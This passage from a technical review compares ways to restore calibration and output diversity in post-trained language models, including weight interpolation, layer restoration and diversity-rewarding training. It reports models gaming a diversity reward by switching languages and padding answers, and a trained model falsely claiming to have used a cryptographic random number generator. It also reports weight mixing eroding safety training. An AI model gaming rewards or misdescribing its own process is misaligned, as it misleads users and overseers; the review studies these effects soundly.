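Llama 3.1 8B has the best calibration result but also the worst side effect, a fall in IFEval from 73% to 39%. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro returns almost to the base model's 0.059 with no loss of accuracy. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, ECE falls from 0.198 to 0.074 and accuracy rises slightly, from 50.7% to 51.0%. At λ = 0.7 the model reaches 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the base model and 29.1% for the tuned one, with an ECE of 0.065 instead of 0.320. Hu and colleagues feature the calibration and accuracy results in the main text but report the fall in IFEval only in the appendix.

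Mixing in a tenth of the base model only slightly lowers the two larger Gemma models' scores on these tests, but it restores only 20% to 30% of their lost calibration. The Qwen models regain more calibration but lose about a quarter to a third of their scores on the hardest maths problems.

Some of the IFEval results are hard to explain. Linear mixtures of Qwen2.5 7B scored 50.1% at λ = 0.5, 32.7% at 0.6 and 56.9% at 0.9, while spherical mixtures rose steadily from 51.4% at 0.5 to 58.0% at 0.8, then fell to 56.8% at 0.9. The two kinds of mixture scored almost the same on the multiple-choice tests, so something besides the weights may have affected the IFEval scores, such as how the evaluation handled the mixtures' output format. A developer should therefore read a few hundred of a mixture's replies before concluding from its score that mixing helped or harmed the model.

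### Diversity and sampling

On the diversity benchmark NoveltyBench, Hu and colleagues found that some mixtures of Gemma 3 12B's base and tuned weights gave good answers with more variety than the tuned model's. They also tested mixtures on SimBench, a collection of 20 datasets on human behaviour in which a model predicts how a group of people will divide over a question. The best mixture scored 20.4, the tuned model 18.2 and the base model 7.7. Most of this predictive ability therefore came from post-training, and mixing added a little.

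The sampling test by Jang and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the amount of tuning left in the weights affects output variety. They tested models with the weights θ_base + λτ, where τ is the tuned weights minus the base weights. This is the interpolation formula in another form. They used the same prompt, with three worked examples, at every λ, so only the weights changed.

For Qwen2.5 7B, the mean total variation distance from the targets was 0.198 without the update, 0.248 with a quarter of it, 0.291 with half, 0.379 with three-quarters and 0.459 with all of it. The average probability of the model's most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.85. For OLMo-2, where τ covers only SFT, the distance stayed at 0.234 with a quarter of the update, then rose to 0.254 with half and 0.317 with all of it.

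Keeping half the update removed 64% of the sampling error that tuning added in Qwen2.5 and 78% in OLMo-2. No mixture with λ below 1 did much better than the base models, which are poor samplers themselves.

The same formula allows λ above 1, which exaggerates the tuning. At λ = 1.25, Qwen2.5's distance rose to 0.519, and its most likely answer took 95% of the probability. Hu and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B at λ = 2, where it scored 10.4% on IFEval, solved 0.6% of the hardest maths problems, and had an ECE of 0.672 on MMLU-Pro. So overconfidence keeps growing as λ increases, even after the model has stopped being useful.

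### Toxicity and hazardous knowledge

Mixing also brings back the weights of a model that has had no safety training. Hu and colleagues tested every mixture of two models on ToxiGen, a toxicity test where higher scores are safer, and on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous subjects where lower accuracy is safer.

| λ | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5 7B, WMDP |
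|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing hardly changes hazardous knowledge. Most mixtures score a point or two above both the tuned and base models, which fits their slightly higher accuracy on other knowledge tests. Toxicity worsens much more, and most of the damage occurs by the time the base model makes up a tenth of the mixture. At λ = 0.9, Gemma has lost 28 points of its tuned model's 43-point advantage over the base model, and Qwen has lost its entire advantage.

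The same Gemma mixture scored within a point of the tuned model on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, so a developer who checked only helpfulness might miss this and conclude that the model was almost unchanged.

Hu and colleagues argue that a mixture is at least as safe as a base model that anyone can already download. In their ToxiGen results, all nine Qwen mixtures scored below the base model, though by no more than 2.5 points. The argument is a reasonable defense of publishing the method, since people who want to misuse a model can already use the base model. It is much less relevant to a company considering a mixture for its customers, because the mixture would replace the tuned model, not the base model.

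Neither test measures whether the mixture still refuses harmful requests. The paper also didn't test any λ between 0.9 and 1, so it isn't known whether an even smaller share of the base model would keep the safety training intact.

### Restoring selected layers

A uniform mixture changes every layer by the same proportion, but the loss of diversity may be concentrated in some layers. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* introduces Selective Layer Restoration, which replaces one continuous block of the tuned model's layers with the corresponding base layers.

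To choose the block, the developer asks the model for random characters, with prompts such as "Generate a random integer in the range [0, 5]", and records the probabilities for the first token of its answer. The total probability of the permitted characters measures how well the model follows the instruction, and the entropy among them measures diversity. The test uses only 20 prompts for digits and 20 for letters, so trying every possible block takes between 30 minutes and an hour on one data-centre GPU. Among the blocks that keep at least 90% of the tuned model's total probability on permitted characters, the developer chooses the one with the highest entropy.

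This selected layers 12 to 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5 7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B, with layers numbered from 0. The study then compared these models with uniform mixtures, whose mixing ratio it chose with the same test.

The study reused the 40 questions with many right answers from Zhang and colleagues' tests and sampled 128 answers to each. For all the models, it used min-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. The first number below is coverage of the known right answers, and the second is precision, the share of responses that were right.

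| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model | 20% / 99% | 9% / 100% | 10% / 99% |
| Uniform mixture | 29% / 98% | 12% / 98% | 12% / 99% |
| Restored layers | 46% / 97% | 23% / 98% | 31% / 98% |
| Tuned, verbalized sampling | 37% / 95% | 25% / 98% | 19% / 93% |
| Restored, verbalized sampling | 64% / 92% | 32% / 97% | 36% / 92% |
| Restored, temperature 1.5 | 62% / 95% | 41% / 96% | 51% / 98% |

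Restoring layers more than doubled coverage in every model and lowered precision by one or two points. It also combines well with verbalized sampling, here with four answers per call. But raising the temperature of the restored model did better on Qwen and Gemma and nearly as well on Llama. This method also needs no list of candidates, so developers who can change the weights may have less use for verbalized sampling on short answers.

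Restoring layers also increased diversity in longer text. Llama's diversity on poems rose from 0.144 to 0.240, while a judge model's quality score fell from 79.0 to 75.4. The uniform mixture had about the same quality but a diversity of only 0.153. Across all three models and three kinds of creative writing, the paper reports 42.5% higher diversity and 2.1% lower quality. That average is doubtful because Qwen's diversity scores for stories are identical to its scores for poems, which looks like a copying error.

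The study also reports large gains in maths. It sampled 64 solutions from each model to each of 100 grade-school problems, all of which the tuned model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. Restoring layers raised the share of problems that Llama solved at least once from 66% to 95%. This selection of problems left plenty of room for improvement but excluded those that the tuned model reliably solves, some of which the restored model might fail.

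To check that the choice of layers mattered, the researchers restored the same number of layers at the start or end of the network. In Llama, restoring the first six layers did not change coverage. Restoring the last six raised it to 27%, compared with 46% for the chosen layers, and lowered precision to 90%. The Qwen comparison contains a mistake. Qwen2.5 7B has 28 layers, so the chosen block, layers 12 to 27, is also the last 16 layers, yet the paper reports 98% precision for the chosen block and 70% for the "late" block. The Llama and Gemma results are still good evidence that some layers matter more than others, but only for models of 8 to 9 billion parameters.

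### Splitting the network in two

In *Controlling the Diversity–Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models*, Sumita, Iwata and Tanaka (2026) combined the tuned model's lower layers, those nearest the input, with the base model's remaining layers. They expected the upper layers to have more influence on what a model says and the lower layers on its wording. They tried every split in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, generating ten outputs for each of 500 inputs in translation, summarisation, stories and dialogue.

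Outputs generally differed more in meaning when more layers came from the base model. Some combinations also produced more varied wording than either original model. This happened mostly when the tuned model supplied few or a moderate number of the layers, and in Llama 2 those combinations tended to produce lower-quality text. The added variety isn't necessarily an improvement, since garbled text also varies a lot.

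For translation and summarisation, Sumita and colleagues compared the combined models with the base and tuned models sampled at temperatures from 0 to 2. They plotted diversity against quality and measured the area in which at least one of a method's settings was as good or better on both. When they measured diversity of meaning, the area for Llama 2 translations was 17.6 thousandths for the combined models, 7.1 for the base model and 7.7 for the tuned model. For Qwen2.5 translations, the areas were 11.5, 12.0 and 0, so a user could have sampled from the base model instead of combining the two. When they measured diversity of wording, the combined models did better in every comparison.

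The prompts left out the chat format that the tuned models learn during post-training, which put those models at a disadvantage. This probably explains why Qwen's tuned version scored below its base model on quality, and it makes the combined models look better by comparison. The study also didn't measure quality for stories and dialogue, where people are most likely to want variety.

The two layer studies disagree about where to put the base model's layers. Using its late layers reduced precision in Llama 3.1, but every combination that Sumita and colleagues tested ends with base layers. The models and tasks differ, and a short answer that must match a list allows less variation than a summary. For now, a quick test on the model in question is a better guide than a general theory of what each layer does.

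Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues divide the update more finely, separating each layer's weight change into strong and weak directions and scaling them separately, with no mixing ratio to choose. They designed the method to help fine-tuned models handle unfamiliar data and tested it mainly on image models, so its effect on calibration and diversity in chat models is still an open question.

### Weight averaging in released models

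Developers do average weights in models they release, but usually for other reasons and without mixing a tuned model with its base. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a base model made by averaging only the last six pretraining checkpoints, each about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on later ones.

*Limite 1B* (2026) has the closest stated aim, which was to improve a base model with a small amount of high-quality data without making its output less diverse. Its developers trained three copies of one base checkpoint on about 6 billion tokens, including some post-training data, and averaged the three copies' weights equally. Accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 61.8% to 68.4%, or from 59.2% to 80.2% when the model reasoned first. The averaged model outperformed each of the three copies. The average did not include the base checkpoint itself.

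Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* comes closest to this remedy. Its developers averaged several preference-tuned checkpoints, then mixed 90% of that average with 10% of a checkpoint from before SFT and preference tuning. They did this to recover the model's performance on very long documents. The earlier checkpoint had already received extra training on reasoning, so it wasn't a raw base model.

Averaging weights doesn't always help enough to be worth using. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tried several averages of late pretraining checkpoints, found none better across the board, and kept a single checkpoint.

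These reports show that averaging is practical at release time, and SmolLM3's developers used a ratio that Hu and colleagues tested. But none of the four developers mixed a raw base model into a finished assistant to restore its calibration or diversity.

### When the trade is worth making

Mixing is hard to recommend if the only goal is to correct the model's confidence. A developer who has the weights can also read the option probabilities and correct them with temperature scaling, which doesn't change the model's answers or its safety training. Mixing makes more sense if the developer also values the mixture's higher accuracy on knowledge questions, and if a program will use the answers in a fixed format that the developer can check.

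The case is stronger for diversity, because mixing changes what the model writes without adding tokens to each call. Restoring selected layers has given the best results so far. It would suit generating synthetic training data or a large pool of story ideas, since a filter can remove toxic or malformed text before anyone sees it. A public chatbot lacks that safeguard, and Sumita and colleagues warn that their combined models may have lost some safety behaviour. Neither layer study measured how much.

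Mixing weights avoids further training but can therefore require more testing. Each new ratio or block of layers makes a different model, and the developer has to check again that it follows instructions, stops when it should and refuses dangerous requests. This is manageable for a company that already runs such tests on every release, but much harder for someone who downloaded two sets of weights because averaging them required no training. Users of closed models can't mix the weights because they have neither set.

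## Rewarding variety during training

Mixing weights restores variety after training has removed it. A developer who runs the preference tuning can instead try to prevent the loss by changing the pairs of responses that training compares, the penalty for diverging from the reference model, or the reward. These changes require access to the weights and a training run, but most of them don't increase the computation needed to generate each reply.

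### Choosing rarer winners

Developers often build preference pairs by sampling several responses to a prompt, scoring them with a reward model, and pairing the best with the worst. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is chosen. Its method, DivPO, pairs a rare good response with a common poor one and then applies the ordinary DPO loss.

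Suppose five responses have rewards of 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0. DPO would pair the 10 with the 0. In DivPO with a threshold of 20%, the possible winners are the responses within 2 points of the top (10 and 9), and the possible losers are those within 2 points of the bottom (1 and 0). DivPO then pairs the rarer of the top two with the more common of the bottom two. Rarity can be measured by the response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by a judge model.

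In the first test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and occupation. The original model chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The researchers sampled 10,000 replies from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of correctly formatted replies. "Online" training generates new responses as the model changes.

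| Model | Different values | Correct format | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Online DPO lost the most variety because the model kept training on its own increasingly similar replies, while online DivPO gained the most. But training and testing used the same single prompt, and these DivPO versions defined rarity by how often names, cities and jobs appeared, which is close to what the test counts. The result shows that DivPO can increase a chosen kind of variety, but it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on other prompts.

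The second test used 5,000 story titles for training and 1,000 others for evaluation. For each title, the model listed five words that could appear in the story. At a threshold of 30%, DivPO's lists had 74.6% more unique words than DPO's, with a 6.4% lower reward-model score. The gain was much smaller for full stories, although the paper's abstract presents the 74.6% as a gain in story diversity. When the original Llama model wrote paragraph-long stories from the lists, those from DivPO's lists had 15% more unique words than those from DPO's and scored 2.3% lower. Raising the threshold to 50% increased these differences to 30% and 6.7%.

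### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changed the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's responses. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the responses the model writes, which is high when the reference model finds them unlikely. In the ordinary objective, β therefore rewards variety and punishes unfamiliar responses with equal strength. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy its own weight, η:

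E[r(x, y)] + η · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

To find the best π, set the derivative for each response to zero, with a constant that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. This gives η log π = r + β log π_ref + constant, and therefore

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(β/η) · exp(r(x, y) / η)

The weight η determines how strongly a difference in reward affects the probabilities, and the ratio β/η determines how much of the reference model's preference remains. When η equals β, the formula is the standard RLHF solution. Setting η to twice β takes the square root of every probability in that solution and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a 90/10 split between two equally good responses becomes 75/25.

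This applies a temperature of η/β to whole responses, which sampling software can't do but training can approximate. Like other kinds of flattening, it also weakens the preference for better responses.

The right amount of flattening depends on why raters disagree. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, ordinary RLHF with β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model would produce that response 99.9999% of the time. Doubling η to 0.2 lowers this only to 99.9%, and matching the 80/20 split requires η to be 1. Slocum and colleagues found that SPL worked best at settings between ordinary RLHF and proportional representation. They suggest that some disagreement is noise, which a model shouldn't reproduce.

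They trained Mistral 7B Instruct on a dataset of human preferences and compared SPL with DPO at raised temperatures, plotting each of three diversity measures against each of three quality measures. SPL had the better trade-off in all nine plots when DPO used temperature alone, and in six when DPO could also use min-p, top-p or top-k. Quality still fell as η rose, but SPL's text stayed mostly readable at settings where a raised temperature produced nonsense.

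In a separate test on mathematics, they trained another version of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback's AI-labelled preferences. The results below are percentages of problems with at least one right answer after 1 or 128 attempts. "Hard" GSM8K problems are those on which Mistral 7B Instruct needed more than 64 attempts.

| Method | GSM8K easy, 1 | GSM8K hard, 1 | GSM8K hard, 128 | MATH hard, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
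| DPO | 34.2 | 1.4 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 26.4 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 30.6 |
| SPL, η/β = 1.1 | 24.3 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 29.2 |
| SPL, η/β = 1.2 | 21.9 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 31.9 |

SPL's gains require many attempts at each problem and a way to recognise the right answer. With only one attempt at each easy question, accuracy would fall by about ten points. Even on hard problems, the better SPL setting differs between the two datasets, and when both methods used min-p, DPO did better on GSM8K and SPL did better on MATH.

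### Reversing the divergence

Another way to change the penalty is to reverse the direction of the KL divergence. The ordinary penalty averages over the tuned model's responses, so it rises only a little when the model stops giving a response that the reference model gives. Suppose the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the tuned model gives one of them 99.99%. The ordinary divergence is 0.69, which is about as high as it can go in this example. The forward divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, is 3.9 and keeps growing as the other response becomes rarer.

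Li et al. (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, used forward KL and the related Jensen–Shannon divergence in reinforcement learning on maths problems and database queries. They compared their method with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With the ordinary penalty, the trained model's success rate over many attempts often fell below the base model's. Across Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, they report that their method was more accurate than GRPO, both with one attempt and with many. The method needs samples from the initial model, but that model doesn't have to run during training.

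This is compatible with the earlier result from GX-Chen and colleagues that forward KL doesn't make equally good answers equally likely, because preserving alternatives that the initial model already writes is an easier goal.

Loosening the penalty is risky too. *SAGE* (2026) concludes from earlier work that weakening or replacing it often destabilises training. The model may then exploit flaws in the reward or become less accurate when given a single attempt.

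### An update for two equally good answers

The reward can favour rare answers directly. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and an equally good one 10% of the time, and each earns a reward of 1. The average reward is also 1, so neither answer scores above average, and ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the split at 90/10.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides each reward by the answer's probability, estimated from its frequency in the group of responses. For example, nine of ten responses might give a common answer and one a rare answer, each earning a reward of 1. The scaled reward is then 1/0.9, or about 1.11, for each common response and 1/0.1, or 10, for the rare one. The average is 2, so each common response is about 0.89 below average and the rare one is 8 above. Training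 therefore shifts probability towards the rare answer until the two answers are equally likely.

Ordinary training does more harm when the model also makes mistakes. Suppose it gives the common answer 72% of the time, the rare one 8%, and a wrong answer with a reward of 0 the other 20%. Both good answers then have a reward 0.2 above the average. In the paper's simplified account of training, the push on each answer equals its probability times this advantage, which is 0.144 for the common answer and 0.016 for the rare one. Under these equations, by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1.4%, the common answer is about 34 times as likely as the rare one, up from 9 times. The exact solution with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 9, so the increase comes from the path that training takes without the penalty.

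On a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions, GRPO settled on one region, while inverse probability scaling found all four and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the distance fell less, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

The method is harder to apply to text than to a grid, because a program first has to decide which responses count as the same answer. Without a KL penalty, the method also makes each answer's probability proportional to its reward, so bad answers need rewards close to zero. If two good answers each have a reward of 1 and a hundred poor ones each have a reward of 0.1, the poor answers together get 83% of the probability.

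MARA, the algorithm from GX-Chen and colleagues, changes rewards only for answers above a quality threshold. It picks one good answer with high probability under the reference model as an anchor, then raises the rewards of rarer good answers so that the solution to the KL objective gives all good answers equal probability. In the 90/10 example with β at 0.05, a bonus of 0.05 × ln(9), or about 0.11, for the rare answer offsets the common answer's higher probability under the reference model.

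GX-Chen and colleagues report greater diversity with no loss of quality on language tasks with and without checkable answers, and in a model that designs molecules. The method needs little beyond the reference model's probabilities, which training with a KL penalty already calculates. But the threshold has to be reliable, because the bonus grows as a response becomes less likely. If the reward model scores garbled text above the threshold, that text will get a larger bonus than a well-written response.

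Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, introduced DMPO, which adds a separate term to GRPO. For each group of responses, DMPO calculates target shares that rise with reward and penalises the squared difference between these targets and the model's own shares. In a group of two equally good answers, each has a target of 50%.

To avoid favouring short responses, DMPO calculates the model's shares from the average log probability per token. This makes the term weak for long text. If one 100-token response is nine times as likely as another, their calculated shares are 50.5% and 49.5%, so the term hardly corrects the imbalance.

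On a set of optimisation problems such as route planning, DMPO reached 43.9% of a reference solver's quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On a version with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. These results suggest that DMPO explores better, but they measure the quality of the solutions, not their variety.

### Grouping responses by meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier to detect whether two responses mean the same thing. Their method, DARLING, multiplies a response's quality reward by the share of other responses in its group that differ from it. Suppose four programming jokes are equally good, but two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each bug joke differs from two of the other three, so its reward is multiplied by two-thirds, while the rewards for the other two jokes are unchanged.

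The experiments used Llama models trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with a reward model scoring quality. The win rates in the table below are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and the last column shows the average number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench.

| Model | General instructions | Creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
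| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING beat GRPO on both quality and diversity. Besides adding a diversity reward, Li and colleagues stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation, a step in GRPO that can magnify noise in the reward. Dropping this step alone raised the 8B GRPO model's win rate on general instructions from 48.7% to 52.6%, which is 60% of DARLING's gain. It raised the number of distinct answers only from 2.08 to 2.28, so most of the increase in diversity depends on the diversity reward.

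The gain in quality also depends on the prompt. On a set of hard prompts, mostly maths and coding, the 8B DARLING model won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%. The margins of error overlap, but there is no sign of an improvement.

For competition mathematics, the quality reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a second classifier judged whether two solutions used the same strategy. Averaged over four contests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 26.9% right on one attempt with DARLING and 23.4% with GRPO. With 128 attempts per problem, it solved 61.0% of the problems at least once with DARLING and 53.4% with GRPO. For the 14-billion-parameter model, DARLING's gains over GRPO were 3.9 points on one attempt and 10.2 points with 128. The paper's text gives the 3.9-point gain as 1.9, but its results for the four contests average to 3.9. Three of the contests have only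 30 problems each.

Unlike SPL, DARLING improved accuracy on the first attempt as well. This may be because DARLING gives no reward for a wrong solution, however unusual, whereas SPL's entropy term rewards every kind of variety.

### Gaming the measure of difference

A model can learn to score well on a measure of variety without offering more useful answers. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences that appear in only one response. On competition maths, average accuracy on one attempt fell to 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's. Some responses switched languages, and others continued after the final answer with comments on how hard the problem was and what the model had learned. On conversational prompts, the same reward produced good win rates but only 3.59 distinct answers.

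The trained classifier is harder to exploit, but it matched human judgements only 78% of the time. NoveltyBench scores responses with a different classifier trained on the same human annotations, so a model that learned to exploit the first classifier could also score well on the benchmark.

Some of DARLING's sample responses suggest that this happened to some extent. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the original 70B model answered 53 four times. The trained model improved on this by answering 53, 73, 67 and 53, but it surrounded the numbers with long, varied explanations. In all four responses it also falsely claimed to have generated the number, three times naming a cryptographic random number generator. When asked for one shop and no reasoning, it gave a paragraph of reasons each time. Two of the four responses named the same shop. Li and colleagues count these as meaningfully distinct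 because the reasons differed, though a user who wanted another shop probably wouldn't.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) adds several safeguards in a method called MODA. MODA samples five responses from the original model to set a quality threshold for each prompt, and a new response gets a diversity reward only if it passes that threshold. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, switching languages and formatting tricks. The diversity reward is the embedding distance to the nearest other response, so near-copies get a low reward even if another response is very different.

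### Variety on request

Most of these methods build variety into every reply, which is unwelcome when a question has one right answer. MODA makes variety optional. During training, the model answers each prompt in six roles, which the prompt identifies only by number, and the reward is higher when a role's answer differs from the others. Users can then include the role numbers to get varied replies or leave them out to get an ordinary one.

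MODA increased Qwen3 8B's embedding diversity by 155.5% on four sets of open-ended tasks. The model's average accuracy on seven general tests rose by 10.3 points, to 7.0 points above the strongest DivPO version. MODA's reward also includes quality, so the accuracy gain doesn't show that variety itself makes the model more capable.

The embedding score is close to what MODA trains on, so a direct count of answers is more convincing. In 100 replies to "Name a shade of blue", MODA produced 40 different shades. The original model produced 18, and the prompt that asks a model to start by writing a random string produced 16.

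In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) achieved optional variety through SFT, without a diversity reward. They collected answers to each prompt from several teacher models and selected a set that covered as many features as possible. They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of certain special tokens in the prompt. Because training pairs different good answers with different noise, the model can learn to use the noise to choose an answer. New noise at each call then produces a different answer.

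The results below are for stories of about 800 words, with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts. Each cell gives embedding diversity, then quality out of 100 according to judge models.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.2 / 36.1 | 29.9 / 36.0 |
| Ordinary SFT | 30.9 / 43.7 | 29.6 / 41.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 / 42.3 | 40.7 / 40.4 |
| Selected answers, no noise | 40.1 / 41.8 | 38.4 / 44.3 |
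| PRISM | 41.4 / 51.0 | 39.6 / 48.8 |

Training on the selected answers without noise gave nearly all of PRISM's diversity. This supports earlier evidence that SFT narrows a model mainly when its data are narrow. The noise mostly improved quality, which is harder to explain because the noise contains no information about good writing.

Verbalized sampling achieved slightly more diversity than PRISM without any training, but its stories scored more than 8 points lower. A developer who only needs variety could therefore use the prompt, but one who also needs well-written stories has a reason to train the model.

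PRISM's results on problems with checkable answers are less striking. Given 64 attempts per problem, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained with PRISM solved 79.0% of a set of maths problems at least once, compared with 76.6% for ordinary SFT and 78.2% for SFT with generic noise. Xu and colleagues found that models trained with PRISM kept more variety during later reinforcement learning, so the method may help when used before preference tuning, as well as in place of a diversity reward.

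### Effects on calibration

Published tests of these methods focus on quality and diversity. Only Slocum and colleagues measured calibration directly, using Mistral 7B's option probabilities on MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made calibration worse than it was after SFT. As η rose above β, SPL's ECE and Brier score improved and were soon better than the SFT model's. SPL's accuracy stayed close to DPO's and was slightly higher at the mildest settings.

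This is encouraging, but fitting a temperature to the DPO model afterwards might work as well. For one-letter answers, SPL's exact solution is the DPO solution at a temperature of η/β. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare SPL with DPO at a fitted temperature. They report the calibration results only as plots, for one 7-billion-parameter model.

No one seems to have published calibration results for DivPO, DARLING or the methods that rescale rewards. Their effect on calibration is hard to predict, because making several good stories equally likely doesn't teach a model how often its factual answers are right. Unlike the rewards for honest confidence, these objectives don't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

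### The cost of training for variety

How much extra computation these methods need depends on what training the developer already planned. DARLING's run for the smaller Llama model generated about 800,000 responses (10,000 prompts, eight responses each, ten passes) on eight data-centre GPUs, but ordinary GRPO would have needed the same number of responses. DARLING mainly adds comparisons between the responses in each group, which come to 28 pairs for a group of eight. MARA and inverse probability scaling add mostly arithmetic. DivPO needs more candidate responses if the developer would otherwise have used existing preference pairs. Its word-list experiment sampled 100 responses for each of 5,000 titles.

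Someone with a finished model would have to do a whole extra training run and then check the result. The tests of DivPO and DARLING didn't measure whether the models still refused harmful requests. That matters most for methods that reward a response for being unlike the others, because a reply that complies with a harmful request differs in meaning from seven that refuse it, and only the quality reward would discourage the compliant reply.

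## Training toward a target distribution

Rewards for variety make a model's answers differ more from one another, but most don't specify how often each answer should appear. A developer can instead train the model to match a target distribution, which may be wider or narrower than the model's current one. Suppose a prompt describes a biased coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time and asks for one flip. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct, a small open model, gives heads a probability of 67.8%. The correct distribution is much less varied, with an entropy of 0.05 bits instead of 0.91. Training with a reward for entropy alone would move the model to an even split, where the probability of heads is still 49.5 percentage points too high.

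In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained this model to follow stated distributions. They measured its error as excess TV, which is the total variation distance from the target minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance. When they trained with an entropy bonus and a reward for valid answers, the median error on the training distributions rose from 0.477 to 0.663.

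### A reward for each sample

GRPO compares each response's reward with the group average, so it can't learn from a group in which every response gets the same reward. This happens if we measure how far the whole group is from the target and give every response that score. For example, if the target is 70% A and 30% B, and ten samples contain nine As and one B, the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2 and each sample gets a reward of −0.2. The average is also −0.2, so the model gets no signal to produce more Bs.

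Arabi and colleagues give each sample its own reward, which they call the witness advantage:

A_i = 2 · (q(x_i) − p̂₋ᵢ(x_i))

Here x_i is the answer in sample i, q(x_i) is its target probability, and p̂₋ᵢ(x_i) is its frequency among the other samples. The rewards for the same ten samples are as follows.

| | Each of the nine As | The one B |
|---|---|---|
| Target probability | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Frequency among the other nine samples | 0.89 | 0 |
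| Reward | −0.38 | 0.60 |
| Reward minus the group average of −0.28 | −0.10 | 0.88 |

Training therefore makes B more likely. If the model later overshot and gave six As and four Bs, the rewards would be 0.29 for each A and −0.07 for each B, so training would make A more likely again.

If the frequencies included the sample being rewarded, the rewards would be −0.4 and 0.4, a gap of 0.80 instead of 0.98, and this weaker correction would leave the model's answers slightly too concentrated. Subtracting the group average has a similar but smaller effect. For a 70/30 target, the best solution is 72.5/27.5 with ten samples per group and about 70.3/29.7 with the 64 used in the experiments.

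Arabi and colleagues also tried two simpler rewards. One split 256 samples into four subgroups and compared their scores, which gives GRPO a signal again, but the median TV ended at 0.55, where it had started. The other depended only on whether an answer was too common or too rare. It worked about as well as the full reward except on Zipf distributions, which have many rare outcomes. There the median TV ended at 0.60, versus 0.10 with the full reward. In a group of 64, an answer's frequency among the other samples is either zero or at least 1.6%. An outcome with a target of 0.1% therefore always looks too rare or too common, and this reward keeps raising its probability until it reaches about 1.1%.

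### Results on stated distributions

The main run used 80 distributions from five families and took about one GPU-hour, while the other runs took up to about two and a half. Training reduced the coin's probability of heads from 0.678 to 0.041, which is still eight times the target. The table compares the method with supervised training on the target probabilities, and its first two rows leave out Zipf distributions.

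| | Untrained | Supervised | Witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, training distributions | 0.477 | 0.053 | 0.101 |
| Error, same families with new parameters | 0.483 | 0.094 | 0.161 |
| Error, new families | 0.589 | 0.406 | 0.376 |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| IFEval (instruction-following) | 51.2% | 28.1% | 52.8% |

On the new families, the witness advantage removed 36% of the error. The best method without training removed 19%, and it required using knowledge of the target to choose a separate temperature for each distribution. Verbalized sampling removed 12%, although its developers had tested it on much larger models.

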